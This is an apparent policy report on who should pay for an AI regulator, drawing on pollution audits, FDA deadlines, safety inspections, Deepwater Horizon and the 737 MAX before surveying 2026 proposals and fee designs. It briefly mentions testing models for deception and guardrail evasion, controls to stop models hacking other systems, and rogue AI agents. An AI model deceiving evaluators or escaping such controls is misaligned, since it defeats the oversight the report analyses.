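The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because auditors in the new system all faced the same changes. No group had random assignment without re-checks, or re-checks without the higher fee. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few to detect any but the largest differences. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect. But by the second year auditors had also learnt that the re-checks were real, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

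Each change could fail without the others. An auditor assigned at random has no client to please, but might still invent the readings without visiting the plant. An auditor who expects a re-check but depends on the plant for next year's contract has to weigh the risk of being caught against the risk of losing the contract. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking a sample, an honest auditor goes out of business.

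Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since early 2015 the board's software has picked the auditors at random, though J-PAL notes that plants still pay a fixed cost for their audits. As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced the on-site re-checks, and its officials were scrutinising the audit reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission. The 80% figure is for the full package, and the cheaper version Gujarat adopted may not do as well.

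Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but kept their existing rules, under which firms certified their own compliance. The national government then issued its own rules, which came into force on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for candidates in India's civil service examinations, lists random assignment of registered auditors among the rules' main features.

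In a separate experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested random choice of which plants to inspect, rather than random assignment of auditors to plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The board doubled its own inspections at some plants, allocating the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves, presumably because the officials already had a fair idea of where to look. Together, the two experiments favour letting the regulator decide which plants to inspect, but keeping the inspected firm out of the choice of inspector.

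### Drug reviews against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, and in return it agreed to decide faster. By 2008, fees supplied about half of the $680 million it spent on new-drug reviews, and it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months. Congress tied the periodic renewal of the fees to the agency's performance, although no law required it to meet the deadlines (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

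A drug company therefore pays but does not choose its reviewer, and it owes the fee when it applies, so it cannot withhold the money if the agency rejects the drug. Any pressure comes from the review deadline. A rejection meets the deadline as well as an approval does, but a reviewer with an unresolved doubt and two weeks left has to decide one way or the other, and the agency knows it could lose the fees if its reviews are too slow.

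In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline had more safety problems. Of 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the last two months before the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The rate for the other 216 drugs was 3%.

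The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings, replied that the FDA's own records missed many more, and put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures through 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, against 5% of 226 others. The gap shrank from more than fourfold to threefold. These percentages represent few drugs, roughly 14 and 7 in the original comparison and 13 and 11 in the revised one, so counting a few drugs differently can change the result considerably.

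Drugs approved just before the deadline are not a random sample, which is the main difficulty with this evidence. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the last two months before the deadline, and it might turn out to be dangerous even if the reviewers had another year. If this explained the whole pattern, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems, since they took even longer to review. The headline comparison doesn't test this, because it groups drugs approved after the deadline with those approved early.

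In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a similar objection to a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues, saying it left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors in the data. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and the agency had a stake in the answer, which is a reason to check his work, but the objection about confounding would be good whoever made it.

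Other researchers compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law rather than studying the deadlines. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings and no support for the claim that faster reviews had compromised safety. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) did find an increase, from 21.2 new warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs before the law to 26.7 after it. The two papers measure different outcomes, since the later one also counts withdrawals. Neither is strong evidence about fees, because much else changed after 1992, including the kinds of drugs that companies developed and perhaps the FDA's readiness to issue a warning.

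A more recent paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), suggests that deadlines are more likely to be the problem than industry payment. It reports that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges go on to have more serious adverse effects, including deaths. Firms don't pay regulators to meet these informal deadlines. This study is also observational, but difficult drugs have no obvious reason to bunch before a national holiday, so the objection about hard cases is weaker here.

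Hurried decisions probably let some dangerous drugs through, but these studies don't prove that the fees themselves are to blame. Proving that would require comparing fee-funded reviewers with tax-funded reviewers who face the same deadline, and none of the studies does this. A full assessment would also have to count the patients who benefit when a good drug arrives sooner. The more useful lesson for a new regulator is that the 1992 bargain made the agency's income depend on its speed. The NRC's new caps on review fees create a similar dependence.

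### What an independent visit achieves

To judge whether payment weakens inspections, it helps to know how much an inspector achieves when the firm neither pays for the visit nor chooses the inspector. California's workplace safety agency provided a good test because it randomly selected some of the firms it inspected in hazardous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for random inspection but did not receive one.

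The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries, and their workers' compensation costs were 26% lower. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the team had found no discernible harm to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' chances of survival.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later study by the same three researchers of a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose among workplaces with injury rates two to four times the US average. Among 13,251 workplaces, being chosen cut injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At about $3,400 a visit, the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each injury it prevented.

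The federal result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The result may also understate the effect of inspections, because 24% of the workplaces that the lottery passed over were inspected within the following three years anyway, which narrows the gap between the groups. However, the larger trial suggests that 9% was somewhat too high.

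A reasonable benchmark, therefore, is that one independent visit prevents 3% to 9% of injuries. This leaves out deterrence, since firms that behave well because an inspector might come appear in both groups. Neither trial varied who paid, so they cannot show that a fee would have made the inspections worse. They do show that an inspector's independence does not by itself make a workplace safe. A critic who finds many accidents at firms that pay their inspectors therefore still has to show that tax-funded inspectors would have prevented more of them.

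### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, oversaw the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the royalties, which made it one of the federal government's largest sources of revenue after taxes.

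Congress let MMS keep part of the rent on offshore leases and otherwise funded it through ordinary appropriations. The royalties went mostly to the Treasury. MMS did not lose a customer when an inspector found a violation, so its funding does not support the claim, sometimes made, that the industry had bought it.

In *Deep Water* (2011), President Obama's commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill put more weight on the agency's goals and resources. Successive governments wanted the revenue and the oil, and MMS had to both promote drilling and police it. Its budget reached a low point in 1996, just as companies were moving into deeper and more dangerous water. By 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and it could not match the salaries that oil companies offered to engineers.

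The agency also based many of its technical rules on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was both the industry's technical body and its chief lobbyist. MMS had no rule on how to carry out or interpret the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread on the day of the blowout, so even an incorruptible inspector would have had little to check the test against.

Some inspectors were not incorruptible. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on an MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where staff had accepted hunting trips and tickets to a college football game from companies they oversaw. One inspector examined four platforms belonging to a company while he was negotiating for a job there. This is a payment problem, but a change in the agency's funding would not have fixed it, since the money came from a possible future employer. (A better-known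 scandal at MMS, involving drugs and sex with oil company staff, was in an office that sold oil and had nothing to do with safety inspections.)

The blame therefore falls mainly on the regulator's revenue goal, thin staffing and borrowed rules, in addition to the companies that drilled the well. The government moved revenue collection, leasing and safety into three separate bodies, so the safety regulator no longer had to raise revenue. The National Commission, which investigated the accident, also recommended more industry funding for the safety regulator, through fees, so that its budget would no longer depend on yearly appropriations.

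### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor was feeding it wrong data.

US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify new aircraft, but lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees took part in this system, overseen by an FAA office with a little over 40 staff. The FAA used to appoint these delegates individually, and they reported to it directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them itself. They did their certification work on the government's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their career prospects.

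All three kinds of influence were present here, and there is evidence that the delegates felt it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published these figures in its 2020 final report on the aircraft. The committee also found that several delegates knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, long enough to cause a disaster by Boeing's own assessment, and that none of them told the FAA.

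Delegation doesn't explain everything, though. Late in the design, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds, and some of the FAA's own engineers did not learn of the change. An FAA group, not Boeing's delegates, decided what training pilots needed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. The company had a strong commercial reason to keep training short, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator time. Government inspectors can also fail when the firm controls the information, and they are more likely to fail when they have too few colleagues to look for it.

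FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The committee described a dispute over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, in which managers overruled FAA engineers who wanted a design change. The FAA took no fees from Boeing for certification, so income from the company does not explain why the managers deferred to it.

A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. Without delegation, the FAA would need many more engineers. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects, and introduced civil penalties for supervisors at the manufacturer who interfere with their work. Boeing still pays for the work, but has less control over who does it and what happens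 to them afterwards.

The best short explanation of the regulatory failure is that the regulator delegated work without enough people to check it. Boeing's concealment made the failure worse, but user fees did not contribute to it.

### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The Gujarat trial is good evidence for a package in which someone other than the firm picks the inspector, the fee is known in advance and covers the real cost of the work, and a separate team re-checks a random sample. The re-checks are probably the most necessary part, because only they catch an inspector who is merely lazy. A small number is enough, provided inspectors believe their own work could be re-checked.

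Taxpayers do not have to pay for any of this. Plants in Gujarat still bear the cost of their audits, and tax funding did not protect MMS or the FAA from pressure. The evidence gives a strong reason to reject an arrangement in which a developer hires its own inspector and can replace them after an unwelcome report, but no good reason to reject a levy or a service fee merely because the industry pays it.

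The evidence for other safeguards is weaker but mostly consistent. The drug studies suggest that a regulator should be able to miss a deadline without losing income. The MMS case supports separating safety regulation from any duty to raise revenue or promote the industry, and limiting inspectors' ability to take jobs with the firms they inspect. The FAA case supports keeping enough expert staff in government to check delegated work. The recommendations from the last two cases rest on individual disasters, and nobody has counted the agencies with mixed duties or delegated inspections that never had a disaster.

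How far this applies to AI depends partly on whether a second team can repeat the first team's measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney, and a large difference between the readings usually meant that somebody had cheated. Two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A re-check is still useful, but docking an evaluator's pay for every disagreement would also punish the team that found something the other had missed.

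The number of inspected firms also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who annoyed one of them had little to fear, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If four evaluation firms were assigned at random, each would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same developer again the next year, and its staff might also hope to be hired by that developer. Random assignment would weaken the developer's influence over the evaluator without removing it, so independence would depend more on rules about future employment than it did in Gujarat.

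The outcomes are also harder to count. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a change of a few per cent, but no trial could measure the effect of an inspection on catastrophes that happen once in decades, if at all. A trial could still measure whether inspectors report the truth. An AI regulator could give two evaluation teams, one picked by the developer and one drawn by lot, the same model, tools, time and fee, and compare their findings. Repeating this over enough models would isolate the effect of letting the firm choose its evaluators, which the Gujarat trial could not do.

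## Who has proposed that AI developers pay, and through what kind of body?

Most of the 2026 plans for an American AI regulator would have industry pay for it. They differ on whether a developer could leave the scheme, who would choose the people testing its models, and what the government could do after a bad result. Several are modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms.

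### How FINRA works

Members fund FINRA through assessments and fees. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that dislikes an inspection can't pay a more lenient inspector instead. Like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, this stops the inspected firm from punishing an honest report.

Thomas explains that the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules because, under the "private nondelegation doctrine", a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them. Some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit the rules. The SEC has that power over FINRA but rarely uses it.

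The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's self-regulatory organisation to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

### Plans modelled on FINRA

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Google published a framework with the same structure, which it called a "FARO". According to Thomas, Google would also apply the body's rules to foreign models. In the long run, Google favours reciprocity, with each country testing its own companies' models and recognising other countries' approvals.

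Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. His standards body would choose benchmarks, and any organisation whose model passed certain thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". The lab would share each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The standards body, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, would test what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It could also look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails.

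Labs would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved robust, every model would have to pass them before deployment in the US, whatever its country of origin. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Labs would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

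During the voluntary stage, a lab that expects a bad result can withhold its model, and if it also helps fund the body, it can threaten to stop paying. But a voluntary body can start work without waiting for Congress.

The plan associated with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became public a few days after Hassabis's essay. Claims Journal attributes the details to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. They described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, but it was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would require or what the SEC would do. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted hacking, so they might push for stricter cybersecurity tests than developers would choose, but they have less reason to seek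 strict tests of biological risks.

### Thomas's design in more detail

Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. It has more experience with self-regulatory organisations than any other agency, but it lacks the technical expertise and the security-clearance infrastructure to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. OpenAI also identified CAISI as having the core expertise in its June policy paper.

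The supervisor would approve the organisation's rules and budget, hear appeals and be able to penalise the organisation itself. Thomas would give it the powers of both the SEC and the energy commission. Rejecting rules wouldn't help if the organisation proposed none, so the supervisor could also request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation didn't respond adequately.

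Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each getting a seat, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that suits only itself. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three.

Thomas says the other proposals do not explain who would check compliance. Under his proposal, the organisation's staff would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models, including those a developer uses only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. A formal decision could be appealed to the organisation's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The organisation would mostly handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines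 and the suspension of a released model.

Each developer would also name safety officers, who might need a licence from the organisation to sign off on evaluations. A safety officer could keep the licence after changing jobs, so they might find it easier to refuse an employer's request to approve a doubtful model.

This scheme would still use some public money. A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights has no reason to pay for American tests, so Thomas suggests that the supervisor could test such models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. If a model failed, whoever resubmitted it with a fix would pay for the second test.

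### Licensed private verifiers

Another approach is to license several private verifiers instead of creating one industry body. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed this in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* criticises the bill but describes its tiers in detail:

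- Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor would check every year that they followed it.
- Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the plan was good enough in the first place. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years.

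The Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model, welcomed the bill because verifiers could compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom also asked for more government powers to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

If a developer must retain a verifier, it will presumably choose and pay one. In late November, however, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who pays the auditors as a question to watch. Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also favour the most lenient, as it did among Gujarat's auditors. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for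 Congress, would review the verifiers' independence every year. The Gujarat trial suggests also having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers and set their fees, which developers would still pay.

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which government-authorised private bodies would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection gives developers a reason to join, but also to look for an easy certifier. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, favours a licensing body funded by fees. This would be a stronger tool than optional certification because developers could not go ahead without a licence.

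Anthropic and OpenAI have supported outside checks but have not settled on a single kind of body. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. The legislation would also limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI, and tie further advances to safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), either government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. That choice would probably determine whether taxpayers or developers paid for the tests.

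| Proposal | Who would pay | Body | Main powers | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, June 2026 | Industry, as with FINRA | Self-regulatory organisation ("FARO") | Sets rules for US and foreign models | Supervises the body |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Mostly industry | Standards body with independent experts on its board | Tests models before release, and later decides whether they can enter the US market | Oversees the body and helps with testing |
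| Bessent plan, July 2026 (unnamed sources) | Unclear | Independent regulator | Vets models, by unspecified tests | The SEC oversees it |
| Thomas, July 2026 | Providers of computing power, who pass on the cost | Self-regulatory organisation with an independent majority | Writes rules, audits developers, tests models and imposes lighter penalties | Approves rules and budget, and can write rules itself |
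| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably the developers | Competing private verifiers | Judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate | Licenses verifiers and can impose emergency restrictions |

### The companies' own standards body

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled. Most of what is known about why comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They said the draft lost momentum after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, as relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

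OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. The details again come from unnamed sources. The companies provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. It would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an evaluation.

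The working group had not decided who could join the authority or whether it should test models itself. Some members wanted to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted the centre had enough resources. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

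The authority would presumably depend on its founders for money, and nothing in the reported plan would stop a founder from leaving. It could still be useful, because a common format for incident reports would let outsiders compare companies, and a certified auditor would have a reputation to protect. But the authority would have no legal power to make Meta take part or to stop a founder from releasing a model.

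It may also face a legal problem, since competitors who agree to delay their products can break antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

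### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
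2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several executives who attended the White House meeting did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that the measures might eventually become law.

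At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed on dates for some of this work. In addition to hiring external auditors, they have until 31 December 2026 to form their internal teams and announce how they will put the controls in place. According to CNA, they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

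Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company therefore hires its own auditor and can replace it, much as polluting plants in Gujarat did before 2015. The board committee offers some protection, because an auditor with bad news can report to directors as well as to the managers responsible for the problem. But those directors owe their duties to the company, and no outside team rechecks a sample of the audits.

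Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits, which gives auditing a legal basis that the accord lacks. Saxena (2026), citing Trahan's office, reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, if enacted, would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules. The federal bill also requires annual audits, but the states would lose much of their ability to set stricter terms.

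Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. That will give them a new but difficult chance to legislate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The publicly funded alternative

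Britain pays for its main AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, through taxes. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would give it an extra £120 million. The chancellor confirmed the money in that month's budget. He also announced £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

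The institute is good evidence that a tax-funded body can attract enough expertise to test frontier models. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because it is a research body inside a government department and cannot order a developer to stop. Developers have less reason to pressure an institute that can only advise them than one that could block a release.

A government programme with a public budget can still depend on industry. Britain will spend £165 million on a separate initiative to protect against biological threats, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits to use their models. At face value, the companies' contribution could exceed the government's. Such dependence is less of a concern for a laboratory that uses AI to track disease than for a regulator,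 but a body that relied on free access to the models it tested would have a similar problem.

In the US, a draft of the bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. The sum would pay for 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, with nothing left for computing power. That might be enough for a small testing centre, but it would be tight for a regulator that also had to audit companies and defend its decisions in court.

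While the industry is changing quickly, public funding would have the advantage that an agency could test a model from a new developer, or one that has no backer willing to pay, without first working out whom to charge. Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says that third-party audits alone are not enough. Industry could still fund government review, as it does nuclear and chemical regulation, so his position leaves open who should pay.

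### Capture, and the replies to it

Critics worry that developers might capture the regulator and write rules that are too lenient on themselves, or rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute draws on the history of financial crises to warn against leniency. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects specifically to Amodei's influence. Anthropic is leading the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a large financial interest in the rules even if his concern is genuine.

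Supporters reply that an independent majority on the board would prevent this, but such a majority can be narrow. FINRA has 12 public and 10 industry governors, so an industry bloc needs only two public governors to win if everyone votes. The choice of independent governors matters at least as much as their number. In Thomas's design, a candidate for an independent seat needs majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. He wants people whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let developers keep out their toughest critics. A selection committee with industry as only one of several groups would be safer. Thomas suggests a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics as a possible way to choose the first independent governors.

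A supervisor with a veto is a stronger safeguard if it is willing to use that veto. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, and concludes that any supervisor will follow the politics of the party in power. He treats this as a reason to put more trust in the board. But it also weakens his main way of making the organisation act, the threat that the supervisor will write the rules if the organisation does not. Developers would have little reason to believe that threat under an administration that prefers self-policing.

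Supporters also argue that industry money would let a regulator hire experts. This is probably their best argument, because the US offshore drilling regulator could not match the salaries at the companies it inspected. But only a few companies employ people with the right experience, so even an examiner paid $1 million a year may hope to work for one of them later. Thomas would also borrow staff from member companies to help draft rules.

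Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals, since each rule costs some companies more than others. This incentive should help enforce a rule on the security of model weights, for example, if one company has already paid for good security and another has not. It would not help with a rule that every member dislikes, such as a long delay before release.

The companies' Standards Authority would have no supervisor to reject its rules or write better ones, and the accord has no supervisor either, so the reply based on a government veto doesn't apply to them.

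David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the opposite complaint about cost. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb its fixed costs but companies with many small custom models cannot. A shortage of verifiers could have the same effect. Amuse on X compares such a shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

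The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers only for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. Such exemptions protect start-ups but somewhat reduce safety, because anyone can download a small open model and alter it, which may leave it with few guardrails. Thomas would make companies that deploy open models declare, under penalty, that they have not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. A company with customers and money to lose might take that seriously, but someone running a downloaded model at home would probably ignore it.

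## What should the charge be based on, and how large would it be?

An industry-funded AI regulator could charge developers for its hours of work or for each model it reviews, or it could take a share of their revenue or capital spending. Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The choice affects who pays most, whether small developers can afford the charge, and whether a company can cut its bill without improving safety.

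### Five ways to raise $200 million

Suppose an AI regulator costs $200 million a year. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, that would employ 200 specialists, with nothing left for computing power or offices. The table shows how large each type of charge would have to be to raise the full amount on its own. Except for capital spending, the figures in the middle column are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

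| Basis | What the regulator can charge for | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 200 specialists, each billing 1,500 hours | $667 an hour |
| Models reviewed | 20 reviews | $10 million per review |
| Revenue | $100 billion earned from AI by all covered developers | 0.2% |
| Capital spending | $725 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | 0.028% |
| Computing power | $500 billion spent on computing in US data centres | 0.04% |

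### Charging for the work

Under an hourly fee, like the one COMAH sites pay, developers whose models take longest to assess pay the most. A team of ten working on one model for three months would bill about 3,750 hours, or $2.5 million. Twenty such reviews would raise $50 million, a quarter of the budget. To recover the whole budget from those reviews, the regulator would have to raise the rate to about $2,700 an hour. Staff would spend much of their remaining time writing rules and working out how to test the next generation of models, and the regulator could not fairly bill any single developer for that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers such shared work with its annual fees.

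An hourly fee suits a small developer with a simple model, but not one whose model is as hard to test as Google's. A developer that publishes its model's weights could get a particularly large bill, even if it earns nothing from the model, because the regulator would have to examine what the model can do after a user has removed its safeguards. Hourly fees usefully encourage clear documentation, but they are also dangerous because any developer could save money by keeping quiet about an odd result that would lead to another month of testing.

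A flat fee per model is easier to predict. ControlAI comes closest to proposing one, since its licensing body could charge developers fees similar to those the FDA charges drug companies. The developer that releases models most often would pay the most, whatever its size. A fee of $10 million per review would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and half of revenue for one earning $20 million. An open-weight developer would owe the same fee for a model it gives away.

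A developer could avoid the flat fee by describing a new model as an update to an old one, so the regulator would need a rule on when an update counts as a new model. If the rule counted too many updates as new models, a developer might have to pay $10 million to release a safety fix.

With either charge, developers affect the regulator's income by choosing when to release models. If one company accounted for five of the 20 reviews and postponed them all for a year, a regulator that relied on flat fees would lose $50 million. It would still have to pay its staff, and might hesitate to demand a delay that would reduce its income.

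### Charging by revenue

A charge of 0.2% of AI revenue would come to $80 million for a company with $40 billion of that revenue, and $100,000 for a start-up with $50 million. This would be much easier on small entrants than a flat fee. An open-weight developer with no revenue from its models would also pay nothing.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A developer could spend billions of dollars training a model, use it only inside the company and owe nothing. Companies that sell many products could also argue about which sales count. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price, someone has to decide how much of the subscription is AI revenue. Counting the whole company's revenue would end that argument, but it would put most of the cost on large technology companies with other businesses rather than specialist developers.

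In this example, the company with $40 billion of sales pays 40% of the regulator's budget. It can't legally withhold the money, but it could challenge the charge in court or lobby the legislature to cut the rate. If it left the country, the other companies would have to pay 0.33% of sales instead of 0.2% to keep the budget at $200 million.

### The AI Assessment Fund and capital spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common AI Assessment Fund. It estimates that this would cost each leading company $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

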